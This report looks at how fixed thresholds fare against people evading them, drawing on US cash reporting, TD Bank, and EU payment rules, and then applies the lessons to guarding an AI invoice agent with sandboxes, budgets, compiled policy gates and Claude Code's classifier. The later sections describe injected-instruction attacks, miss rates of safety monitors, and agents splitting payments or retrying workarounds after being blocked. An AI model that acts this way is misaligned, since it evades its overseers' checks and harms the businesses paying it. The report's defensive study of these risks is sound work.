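Staying just under a threshold seldom benefits traders on an exchange, but it often benefits fraudsters and money launderers at a bank, who can make small payments, see which ones go through and adjust. US banks have applied one fixed rule to them since 1972, so banking offers better evidence than trading of how a rule works when people try to get around it.

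### How a rule engine works

A rule engine is a program that runs transactions past a list of rules, which banks call scenarios. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (2021) describes rules that use a transaction's amount, type, time, place and frequency. The common kinds are:

- amount thresholds, which flag a single transaction above a set sum;
- velocity rules, which flag too many transactions, or too large a total, within a set time;
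- lists, for example of risky countries or of words in a payment's description;
- comparisons with an average, which flag an amount far from the usual one.

To apply a velocity rule, the program keeps a record of payments made within a time window and checks them against the rule's limit. Suppose a rule allows five payments per card in any hour. A thief who pays every 13 minutes with one card never breaks it and can make 110 payments a day. With 100 stolen cards, the thief can make 11,000, because the rule counts each card separately.

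Fraud rules can decline a payment before it leaves the bank, while money-laundering rules usually raise an alert. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024) explains that an analyst reviews each alert and decides whether to escalate it or file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. Faster payments leave less time for this review. European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* notes that a bank has ten seconds to clear or reject an instant payment in Europe, so it can't hold one for a person to review.

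### A threshold that inflation changed

In 1972 the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it has never adjusted the figure for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the equivalent sum in 2023 at about $72,880. The rule therefore now covers transactions as small as about $1,370 in 1972 dollars.

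Banks, casinos and other businesses filed 12.9 million of these reports in 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably explains part of the increase, but software has also become better than bank tellers at detecting when several transactions add up to more than $10,000. If the threshold had risen with prices, businesses would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65%.

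The check is as sound as it was in 1972, but inflation has extended the unchanged rule to many transactions that its writers would have considered too small to report. Rising share prices changed the effect of the early US circuit breakers in the same way.

### Why splitting deposits became a crime

The duty to report fell on the bank, so a customer with $27,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 at each of three branches without any single deposit requiring a report. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, a practice known as structuring. The following year, the Treasury required banks to add up related cash transactions over a business day, including those at different branches.

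Adding up a day's transactions catches three deposits of $9,000 if the customer makes them on the same day, but not if the customer makes one a day. Banks therefore also have to report suspicious patterns below the reporting threshold. A rule engine can find the three deposits, but it can't determine why the customer made them, and whether they are a crime depends on the reason. A shop that takes in $9,000 a day may legally deposit its takings every evening. Bank staff told GAO that some customers split a transaction because they feel uneasy about giving personal details.

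Financial institutions therefore report transactions on both sides of the $10,000 threshold. GAO found that they recorded more than 900,000 structuring activities a year from 2019 to 2023. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes much of this reporting, lists transactions below the threshold among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports.

The daily total is also hard to calculate, because banks have to add up transactions both by the person who carries in the cash and by the person who benefits. Since a small deposit may later count toward a reportable total, one large bank records who makes each deposit of $500 or more. Another bank described reports with more than 750 parties. Investigators told GAO that such large reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to follow.

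Many law enforcement officials still value the rule because criminals know about it. They told GAO that avoiding a cash report forces criminals to behave in ways that other checks can detect. A threshold that is easy to avoid can help in this way only if someone also watches for the workaround, so the company with the invoice agent would need to look for split invoices as well as enforce its $10,000 limit. Its limit would also deter less, since a person can go to prison for structuring, while an agent loses almost nothing when a payment is refused.

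### Reports filed and reports used

Law enforcement agencies open few of the cash reports. Institutions filed 167 million from 2014 to 2023, and by the end of 2023 agencies had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also download the reports to their own systems. In 2023 alone, agencies opened less than 3% of the 167 million reports through the portal and their own systems combined.

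These figures are a rough guide to how useful the reports are. An investigator can read a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it, while one agency's system counts a report as opened whenever it appears on a page with other information. A search may also be useful because it covers millions of reports that nobody opens. The tax agency's criminal investigators searched the cash reports about 866,000 times a year between 2023 and 2025 (IRS, 2026).

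GAO surveyed the agencies with direct access to cash reports and estimated that 96% used the reports and 91% considered them important. But about 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. Few agencies track what the cash reports lead to, but IRS investigators do, and on average only about 35 of their cases a year began with one.

Agencies are only slightly more likely to open reports on larger transactions. In 2023, they opened 3.4% of the reports on amounts over $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller amounts. A higher threshold would therefore remove many unused reports, but the reports it removed would be almost as likely to be useful as those that remained.

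Banks have little reason to reduce the number of reports on their own. They can exempt some regular business customers from reporting, but large banks told GAO that an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, but most of the banks and credit unions that gave GAO their own figure put it between $10 and $81.

### Proposals to raise the threshold

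Congress ordered the Treasury to review the $10,000 reporting threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had not published its findings by July 2024. GAO then recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold. Most law enforcement agencies want to keep the current threshold, and GAO estimated that 76% expected an increase to hurt their work.

ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee sent its own bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), to the full House in March 2026. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broad reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes that did not change the threshold. Members of the House Financial Services Committee (2026)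 wrote in June that they were "deeply disappointed" by the omission.

The Treasury has since become more open to a change. At a hearing in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers it was working on higher thresholds that would account for how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). This would spare many ordinary businesses but also make old accounts more valuable to criminals. A launderer at TD Bank already used existing accounts with no history of suspicious activity.

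The Treasury cut the reporting threshold for some money-services businesses near the Mexican border to $200, then raised it to $1,000 after protests and a lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute.

### TD Bank's unchanged rules

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to other charges over its anti-laundering programme. The bank and its US parent agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

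The Department of Justice found that from at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no new monitoring rules and made no substantive changes to the settings of existing ones. The bank did remove at least nine rules. From January 2018 to April 2024, its automated system did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, some of them low-risk. These made up 92% of all transactions by number and 74% by value.

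Most of the 92% gap came from a decision about what to monitor, so the figure does not measure how quickly fixed rules lose their value as volume grows. Since about 2011 the bank had excluded domestic transfers through the US clearing network, most cheques and transfers between its own accounts. For more than a decade it did not systematically check whether those exclusions still made sense, even though its staff repeatedly proposed ways to close the gap.

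TD Bank's handling of Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, is a clearer case of rules that did not fit what they were supposed to monitor. The bank began offering Zelle in 2017 but did not monitor it until March 2020. That August, it added Zelle payments to two rules for wire transfers, which flagged personal accounts with more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. But the bank also capped a customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days. Zelle deposits alone could therefore never trigger an alert, and transfers could trigger one only if a customer used nearly the whole 30-day limit within five days. Customers moved more than $75 billion through Zelle, almost all of it unmonitored.

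In 2021, executives told a regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle with rules. The software did run the two rules on Zelle payments as written.

Banks can discover such problems through below-the-line testing. Investigators examine transactions that fall just short of a threshold, and if enough of them are suspicious, the bank lowers the threshold. This gives the bank some idea of what its rules miss, which it can't learn from its alert queue. TD Bank's staff understood the method well, and one executive described it to an oversight committee in 2018, after another bank had got into trouble partly for abandoning it. But from 2018 to 2022, TD Bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

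The old settings also caused false alarms. A consultant found in 2019 that they were generating so many alerts that staff had less time for high-risk customers. The bank applied the same dollar thresholds to a sole trader as to one of the country's 500 largest companies, so a threshold that suited one could not suit the other.

Three laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank. The largest, led by Da Ying Sze, accounted for about $474 million and sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day. The $10,000 rule led the bank to report much of this cash, but in more than 500 of the reports, covering over $400 million, it did not name Sze as the person making the transaction. Sze had given employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The threshold was correct, but it was of limited use because people left the most important fact out of these reports.

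Managers also held the anti-laundering budget flat while profits grew and postponed new rules to save money. The TD Bank case is therefore strong evidence of what happens when nobody maintains a set of rules, but it is little help in judging how well those rules would have performed if properly maintained.

### European exemptions with a running total

European law normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, meaning that customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows exceptions for small payments, but with cumulative limits:

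| Type of payment | Limit per payment | Limit since the last authentication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online and other remote payments | €30 | €100 in total or five payments |
| Contactless payments in person | €50 | €150 in total or five payments |

A provider can apply the limit on either the total or the number of payments. Unlike the daily total in the US cash rule, the running total has no time window. A thief who makes one €30 payment a week will still reach the limit, unless the card's owner authenticates a payment in the meantime, which resets the total.

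The regulation's €100 limit for remote payments applies to the total of *previous* payments. If a provider reads this literally and leaves out the current payment, a customer can make four payments of €30, or €120 in total, because the first three add up to €90.

These limits cap the loss on each customer but not the total loss. A fraudster with the details of 1,000 cards could still take about €100 from each.

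### Exemptions that depend on measured fraud

The same regulation allows larger payments without authentication if the provider's own fraud rate is low enough:

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider calculates its fraud rate for remote card payments by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all such payments over the past quarter. It does the same for credit transfers. The provider must also assess the risk of each payment in real time, looking for signs of fraud such as an unusual location or malicious software. If a rate stays above the maximum for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption at that level until the rate has been at or below the maximum for a quarter.

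TD Bank could leave its rules unchanged for years because none of the cases they missed forced it to change them. Under the European rule, a provider that lets through too much fraud loses its exemption from authenticating customers, even if no one has identified which part of its checks is at fault. Because customers dislike authentication, the rule also gives providers a commercial reason to reduce fraud.

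The mechanism is slow, though, and an attack that lasts one weekend can be over before the end of the quarter. The mechanism also limits the proportion of fraud, not the amount. A provider with €1 billion of card payments in a quarter can have up to €600,000 of fraud and still exempt payments of up to €250. A provider with ten times the payments can have up to €6 million of fraud.

The design also depends on somebody noticing what the checks miss. Customers usually complain when a thief spends their money, so a provider can count fraud fairly well. Nobody complains about laundered money in the same way, so a similar rule for laundering would reward banks that failed to look for it. The invoice company would have the same problem with any false invoice it never discovered.

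### What happened to payment fraud in Europe

Payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 but remained at around 0.002% of the value of all payments, according to joint figures from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). The rate is rounded so heavily that it could have risen noticeably and still appear stable.

A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts fraudulent credit transfers at €2.5 billion, up 24% in a year, and fraudulent card payments at €1.3 billion, up 4%. The EBA concludes that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially with cards. The growing problem is payer manipulation, in which a criminal persuades the victim to make the payment. The victim has the right password and phone, so the check correctly passes the payment even though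 the victim has been deceived.

Criminals may also be using the exemptions. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that card fraud often involves repeated small payments designed to avoid detection or exploit an exemption. This pattern doesn't show how much fraud the exemptions allow, because thieves had reasons to keep payments small before the exemptions existed.

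### Rules compared with learned models

A learned fraud model uses past examples to estimate how likely a transaction is to be criminal. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tested several models and a simple rule on 1.43 million transactions from SAML-D, a synthetic dataset with the laundering transactions labeled. The rule flagged unusually large payments and payments between banks in different countries. One of the best models used LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees.

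| | Simple rule | LightGBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | About 150,000 | 72 |
| True alerts | 525 | 64 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 0.35% | 89% |
| Laundering transactions missed | 1,172 | 1,633 |
| Share of laundering caught | 31% | 4% |

The rule caught eight times as much laundering as the model but raised about 2,000 times as many alerts. At five minutes per alert, investigators would spend 12,500 hours on the rule's alerts and six hours on the model's. A bank could not sensibly use either on its own.

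The comparison is lopsided because the researchers set the model to raise very few alerts. A lower threshold would have caught more laundering but also raised more false alarms. The rule was also cruder than a real bank's. It caught only about three times as many cases of laundering as a random selection of 150,000 transactions, which would have included about 180.

Models that look for unusual transactions without learning from labelled examples did worse than LightGBM at a similar number of alerts, and one of them, Isolation Forest, was useless at that number. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the field, cites favourable findings on Isolation Forest from other research, so results depend on the data and the number of alerts a bank can handle.

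The review also reports a test at DNB, a Norwegian bank, where a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Another study it cites found 30% fewer false alarms and a 25% improvement in detecting high-risk activity. A real bank can count only the suspicious cases that somebody has identified, so laundering that everyone overlooked does not count as a miss. Tests on synthetic data avoid this problem.

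Papers on money-laundering detection often give a figure for the share of rule-based alerts that are false, but they tend to take it from one another. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) gives over 90%, *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95–98%, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says the share can be over 98%. Each figure comes from a different earlier publication, not from the paper's own measurements. The share must also vary between banks, because it depends on how common laundering is and where each bank sets its thresholds.

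### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data or in the link between the data and the harm. Inflation changed the data for the cash rule by making a $10,000 transaction more ordinary. The move from stolen cards to manipulated payers changed the link, because signs such as an unfamiliar device no longer identify much of the fraud.

A learned model is as fixed as a rule until somebody retrains it. If it was trained on stolen-card fraud, it may give a low fraud score to a scam in which the victim makes the payment at home from their usual phone. Retraining can help, but only once the bank has enough correctly labelled examples of the new fraud. A person who understands a new scam can write a rule for it the same day.

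The labels can also hide drift. If a bank trains its model only on past alerts that investigators have judged, the model learns nothing about laundering that never triggered a rule. It also learns any mistakes the investigators made, including those due to alert fatigue.

### Why banks keep both

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* describes a bank that was testing a combination of rules and a learned model. Transactions first went through 70 to 100 rules. The model then scored the alerts from some of the simpler rules, and in one version of the test, the bank automatically closed those with the lowest scores. A separate team checked the closed alerts. Like below-the-line testing of a rule, these checks can show that the model has begun to discard cases it should keep.

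A model that only screens the rules' alerts can reduce false alarms but can't find laundering the rules missed. If the rules flag 31% of laundering transactions, as in the synthetic test, and the model keeps 80% of the true alerts, investigators receive about 25% of the laundering transactions. To find more, the bank has to improve its rules or run a model on all transactions.

Banks also keep rules because an investigator can see exactly why a rule raised an alert, which is often harder with a model. Some duties are fixed rules too. For example, a bank must report a cash deposit of $10,001 even if its model classifies the money as legitimate business income.

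## Ways to keep fixed rules effective

Developers can strengthen fixed rules by limiting what the agent can access, turning more of the written policy into code, adding a learned check for actions that no rule covers, or updating the rules as conditions change. Each of these changes fixes only some of the invoice agent's failures.

### Limits on the resource itself

A rule against "git push", the command that uploads changes to shared code, fails when the agent writes the command another way, but if the agent's computer has no password for the shared code, the upload fails however the command is written. Anthropic's *Permission modes* distinguishes permission rules, which determine whether the agent has to ask before an action, from isolation, which determines what the action can reach once it runs. The usual form of isolation is a sandbox, an environment where a program can use only the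 files and connections that somebody has opened for it.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic points out that somebody has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. In Claude Code, Claude now lists the sites a command needs, a learned check reviews the list together with the command, and approval opens those sites for that command only.

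Payments can have narrow permissions too. *Issuing for agents*, from the payments company Stripe, describes virtual cards that a business can issue for a single task and that stop working after use. If the invoice company's purchasing system issues one card for each approved order, with a limit equal to the price, a duplicate invoice fails because the card has closed, and a forged invoice fails because no card was issued for it. This comes closer to enforcing "pay only what we owe" than any limit on payment size. But it works only if the agent can't create orders. A supplier who properly bills in instalments also needs several cards.

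### What a daily budget stops

Suppose the company pays 200 invoices a day, averaging $1,000 each. It sets a daily budget of $250,000, and its payment system reserves the amount of each payment from that budget before sending the money.

| Failure | Loss without the budget | Loss with the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fault sends $9,000 payments at 1,000 times the usual rate for 30 minutes | $37.5 million | At most $250,000 |
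| A supplier's system duplicates 1,000 invoices for $9,000 | $9 million | At most $250,000 a day until somebody notices |
| The agent pays a false $45,000 invoice in five parts | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| The agent adds a forger to the vendor list and pays a $9,000 invoice | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| A tired approver passes a forged $50,000 invoice | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The budget caps losses that come from volume and speed, but it doesn't stop a false payment that fits within an ordinary day's spending. An average day leaves $50,000 of the budget unspent, enough for five forged $9,000 invoices. The budget can also delay payments to honest suppliers. Once a fault has used up the $250,000, they have to wait until the next day, and they may also have to wait at the end of a busy month when nothing has gone wrong.

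A rate limit slows losses without capping them. If the company allows one payment a minute, the fault in the first row sends 30 payments in half an hour and costs $270,000. The duplicate invoices would take almost 17 hours to go out, which gives staff a chance to notice them. But a business that needs to make 200,000 payments a day couldn't operate under that limit.

The exact behaviour of a limit matters more at high volume. According to Stripe's *Spending controls*, a new card has a default limit of $500 a day, and every authorization is capped at $10,000. But Stripe adds up spending on a best-effort basis, and the total can lag by up to 30 seconds. At 200 payments a day, a second payment will seldom fall within that delay. At 200,000 a day, about 69 payments would go out in 30 seconds, about $625,000 in total if each was for $9,000. A company that needs an exact limit can put the money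 in a separate account with no overdraft.

Budgets also have to hold when one agent hands part of its work to another. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that splits the budget, so the second agent's allowance comes out of the first agent's. Like any fixed check, a budget can be unsound because of errors in its code. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent could give another an allowance of minus $1,000 and gain $1,000 itself. The next version fixed this, along with a fault that let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out.

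The cost of running the agent is harder to limit than its payments, because nobody knows exactly how many tokens a model will use until it has finished. *Agent Contracts* (2026) concludes that a check between calls can't stop one expensive call from breaking the budget, though it can stop the next. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, tests a stricter approach that estimates each call's cost first and refuses any call that would exceed the budget. In one test, its software and that of *Agent Contracts* each refused all 30 calls and spent nothing, but the test was easy because the budget was too small for even one call. Near a realistic limit, the result depends on the estimate, and a change in pricing can make the estimate wrong. Anthropic, for example, charges a tenth of the normal price for text that its system has recently processed.

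### Compiling a written policy into checks

Most company policies are more complicated than a budget, and somebody has to translate them into code. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that automates most of this work in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, using only conditions from a fixed list that code can test. It does this five times, and a rule needs a majority to survive.
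3. Ordinary code looks for rules that could never work properly, and repairs or rejects them.
4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The third step proved essential. One shop's policy told the agent to establish a customer's identity at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two that look customers up, so no conversation could have continued. The system found the problem by comparing the rule with a table of which tools can satisfy which conditions, and exempted those two tools. When Yu and colleagues switched off all such checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for the shop could not function.

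A gate checks each proposed tool call against the finished rules. It accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer. Each approval covers only one attempt, so an agent whose booking fails has to ask the user again before retrying.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service and on the AgentDojo benchmark of planted instructions:

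| Test | Without the gate | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking: attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0% |
| Banking: harmless tasks completed | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office messaging: attacks that succeeded | 70.5% | 0% |
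| Office messaging: harmless tasks completed | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The researchers counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, which is fairer than using the gate's own rules. The size of the improvement depends partly on their reading of one clause, which they took to require a new confirmation for every change. If one confirmation can cover a batch of announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The airline agent also made only 116 changes with the gate, compared with 353 without it, though it completed at least as many tasks.

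In office messaging, the gate was too strict to be useful. Its rules let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. If a user asks for a summary of an article a colleague posted without naming the link, the gate blocks the agent from opening it, just as it would block a link planted by an attacker. The same approach caused few problems in banking, where users usually name the person they want to pay or have paid them before.

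Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the translation, which make the check unsound. The compiler produced candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline's policy and eight of the twelve in the shop's. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had written no rule for. A missing rule raises no error, so the company would have to look for it. The compiler can also make a rule too strict, as when it turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that refused some cabin upgrades the policy allows.

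Other failures come from the policy itself, so a better compiler would not prevent them. The banking policy allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, much as the invoice company allows payments to listed vendors. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed the injected instructions but paid someone already in the history, and the gate correctly allowed the payment under that policy. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. Yu and colleagues also warn that an outsider who placed a transaction in the history would become a permitted payee.

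Compiling the airline policy took 40 calls to a language model, which incurred no fees on the researchers' own hardware and cost $1.02 with a leading commercial model. The gate then took about three microseconds per decision, while a language model that reviewed each change made the average run 74% longer. The greater burden is the time a person needs to write the list of testable conditions for each new kind of work. Yu and colleagues have published their rules but not the program, so outsiders can inspect the results but can't compile their own policies.

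### Duties and conflicting rules

NOMOS's rules can only forbid an action or hold it until a condition is true. Rules in Cedar, the language AWS customers use, can only permit or forbid an action. A company's policy may also create duties, such as telling the finance director after any change to a vendor's bank details, and may waive a duty in some circumstances. Its rules can also conflict. For example, one rule may require the agent to pay tax bills on the day they are due while another stops all payments during an audit. The agent can't obey both if a bill falls due during the audit.

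A richer policy language can record each duty until the agent has performed it, list the waivers, and state which rule takes priority. A check written in it still can't make the agent act, for the reason Schneider gave about sellers who stop, but it can block further payments until the agent has sent the message. Deciding the order of priority is the difficult part, because many companies leave this to their staff's judgment, and a fixed check can't exercise judgment.

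### Consistent answers can still be wrong

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies fixed rules to the tools agents use. An outside developer may offer a tool that works as described but also secretly copies data, so the system gathers evidence about each tool and applies logical rules to decide whether an agent may use it. Ravindran and Deochake tested it on eight harmless and eight malicious tools.

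With evidence from descriptions, system activity and trial runs, the rules rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the eight harmless ones, an accuracy of 88%. They gave restricted access to the other two malicious tools and to all the harmless ones, so the restriction did not tell them apart. When an analysis of the source code was added, the rules rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones. With the best evidence, a simple scoring program and a language model did as well as the logical rules, so the quality of the evidence seems to have mattered more than the form of the rules.

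A second set of rules checked what agents did with the tools and was right in all 20 test scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake put little weight on this score because they designed the scenarios together with the rules. They warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A rule with a missing exception gives the same wrong answer every time, and that consistency can make the answer look more reliable than it is.

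### A learned check behind fixed rules

Some policies have no precise test. Baracaldo distinguishes hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement by a trained model, which offers no guarantee. Code can block a list of forbidden words, but only a model can attempt to block hateful speech in general. Claude Code's auto mode combines the two kinds of enforcement in a fixed order:

1. The software applies the user's explicit rules. With some exceptions, a matching "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule sends it to a person, and an "allow" rule lets it run.
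2. It allows actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a learned check, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

An action that matches an "allow" rule in the first step skips the classifier. A rule allowing every Python command would therefore keep the classifier from examining some of the most dangerous things an agent can do, so auto mode sets such broad rules aside. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic's *Auto mode config* warns that even these can let through a destructive option that the rule's writer did not anticipate. Users can instead send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but each command then has to wait for a verdict.

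The classifier applies hard denials first, and neither a written exception nor a user's request can lift them. It then applies softer blocks, which a user can lift by asking for the specific action. For example, the agent may overwrite a particular branch's history if the user asks it to, but a request to clean up the project does not authorize it to overwrite shared history.

The built-in hard denial covers sending code, passwords or other sensitive data outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The denial is strict, but it applies only if the classifier, which is a trained model, recognises the leak. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule set by an administrator, which applies before the classifier and which users can't override. Such a rule still has the same weakness as the rule against "git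 push".

If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. After repeated blocks, it prompts a person and resumes auto mode once they approve an action. In an unattended run, nobody is there to respond. Anthropic's original design ended such a run after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, but according to the current documentation, the software refuses the action and Claude keeps working. The threshold therefore no longer limits how many workarounds an unattended agent can try.

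### How well the learned check works

Anthropic's figures for the two-stage classifier show that reducing false alarms increased misses. The first stage, which gives a quick yes or no, wrongly flagged 8.5% of employees' ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which Claude had gone too far. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

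Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again. Across all the attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already studied some of these attacks, so a separate set that it never received is a better test. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If its miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to nearly 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks.

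Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not a miss rate for real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The figure may also understate the risk from a determined attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of passing, there would be a 52% chance that at least one of ten attempts passed.

A second outside test provides less evidence about the classifier, because recent Claude models resisted almost all such attacks without it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to plant instructions in material that the agent read, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode or any other added safeguard.

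Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". It argues for the classifier by comparing it with what people do in practice, including in the study where 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

The main advantage of a learned check is that it can use context. For example, uploading code to a company's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public site may be a leak. The classifier now checks where an upload is going before classifying the command. It also checks a project for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that would discard it. A programmer could write a fixed rule for either case, but would have to anticipate it first.

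The main worry is that the classifier may share the agent's blind spots, since both are Claude models by default. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier, so neither the agent's arguments for a dangerous action nor text on a web page can directly influence its verdict. But the classifier then can't use tool results to confirm that a file or job is the one the user meant, and hiding the text does not help if both models misunderstand a command in the same way.

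Suppose the invoice agent's fixed rules miss 5% of harmful payments and a learned check misses 17%. If the misses are independent, only 0.85% of harmful payments get past both, but if the learned check misses everything the rules miss, the figure stays at 5%. Anthropic's published tests measure the classifier's misses but not how often the agent and the classifier make the same mistake.

Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce it. In a long session, however, the software condenses earlier messages and can drop the limit. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for any limit that must hold reliably.

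### Expiry dates

The simplest way to keep a fixed rule effective is to give each exception an end date. In March 2020, Citigroup loosened a price control from 5% to 15%. If it had set the change to expire after six months, the control would have returned to 5% that September unless somebody had made a case for keeping it at 15%.

A company could let permissions ("allow" rules) expire automatically but keep restrictions ("deny" rules) in force until a person has reviewed them. The worst result of an expired permission is usually an extra request for approval, whereas an expired restriction lets the agent do something the company once considered dangerous.

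The main expense of these reviews is staff time. A company that spends half an hour on each of its 40 rules every quarter needs 80 hours a year. Tired reviewers may also renew every rule without reading it, as approvers do with permission prompts.

Copied rules can also go out of date because Anthropic updates the classifier's built-in rules as it releases new versions. If an administrator replaces the list of hard denials without including the marker that keeps the built-in entries, the classifier loses its rule against leaking data and stops receiving updates to that list.

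### Trial runs on past actions

Before a new rule goes live, a company can run it on a log of past actions. Stripe's fraud service lists past payments that match a new rule, so a business can check whether the rule would have caught the right ones. *How can I test a rule before creating it?*, from Adyen, another payments company, describes a similar test that covers a chosen range of dates and takes several minutes.

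Yu and colleagues found a serious mistake by replaying successful past conversations. A phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler reversed the meaning and produced a rule against sending a request while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check because it used a real tool and a condition that code could test. In the replay, it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, and the system flags any rule that blocks at least 90% of a tool's calls. The replay needed no calls to a language model because the conversations already existed.

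A trial run is better at finding false alarms than misses. The company knows which past payments went smoothly, but a forged invoice that nobody noticed appears in the log as an ordinary one. The log also can't show how an agent would respond to the new rule. If the company wanted to lower its approval limit from $10,000 to $5,000, replaying last month's payments would show how many more would need approval, but not whether the agent would start paying $8,000 invoices in two parts.

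### Mutation tests

A mutation test checks whether the tests for a rule are good enough. A program makes a small, deliberate error in the rule and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they could not have detected that error. For the invoice agent's two preconditions, the errors might include:

| Deliberate error | Test payment that reveals it |
| --- | --- |
| "Under $10,000" becomes "$10,000 or less" | $10,000 to a listed vendor |
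| "And" becomes "or" | $50,000 to a listed vendor |
| The rule ignores the vendor list | $500 to an unlisted payee |

Ravindran and Deochake recommend mutation tests for agent rules, along with test scenarios written by people who did not write the rules. They ran a similar test by deleting the part of their simple scoring program that looked for dangerous combinations of actions. The program still judged all 12 single actions correctly but got four of the eight combinations wrong, so a developer who tested only single actions would not have noticed that the rules were missing.

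Mutation tests take negligible computing time. Testing a hundred deliberate errors on 1,000 payments each would take about a third of a second at the speed of NOMOS's gate. Most of the effort goes into writing the missing tests. A company can use mutation tests to show that it has tested its existing rules thoroughly, but not to discover that it also needs a limit on the total paid to each vendor.

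### Thresholds that follow measured rates

A company can also decide in advance how a threshold will change. European payment firms already lose exemptions when their fraud rates rise. South Korea's trading halts show what can happen when a threshold stays fixed while volatility changes. The invoice company could automatically lower its $10,000 limit whenever losses to false invoices exceeded a set share of payments.

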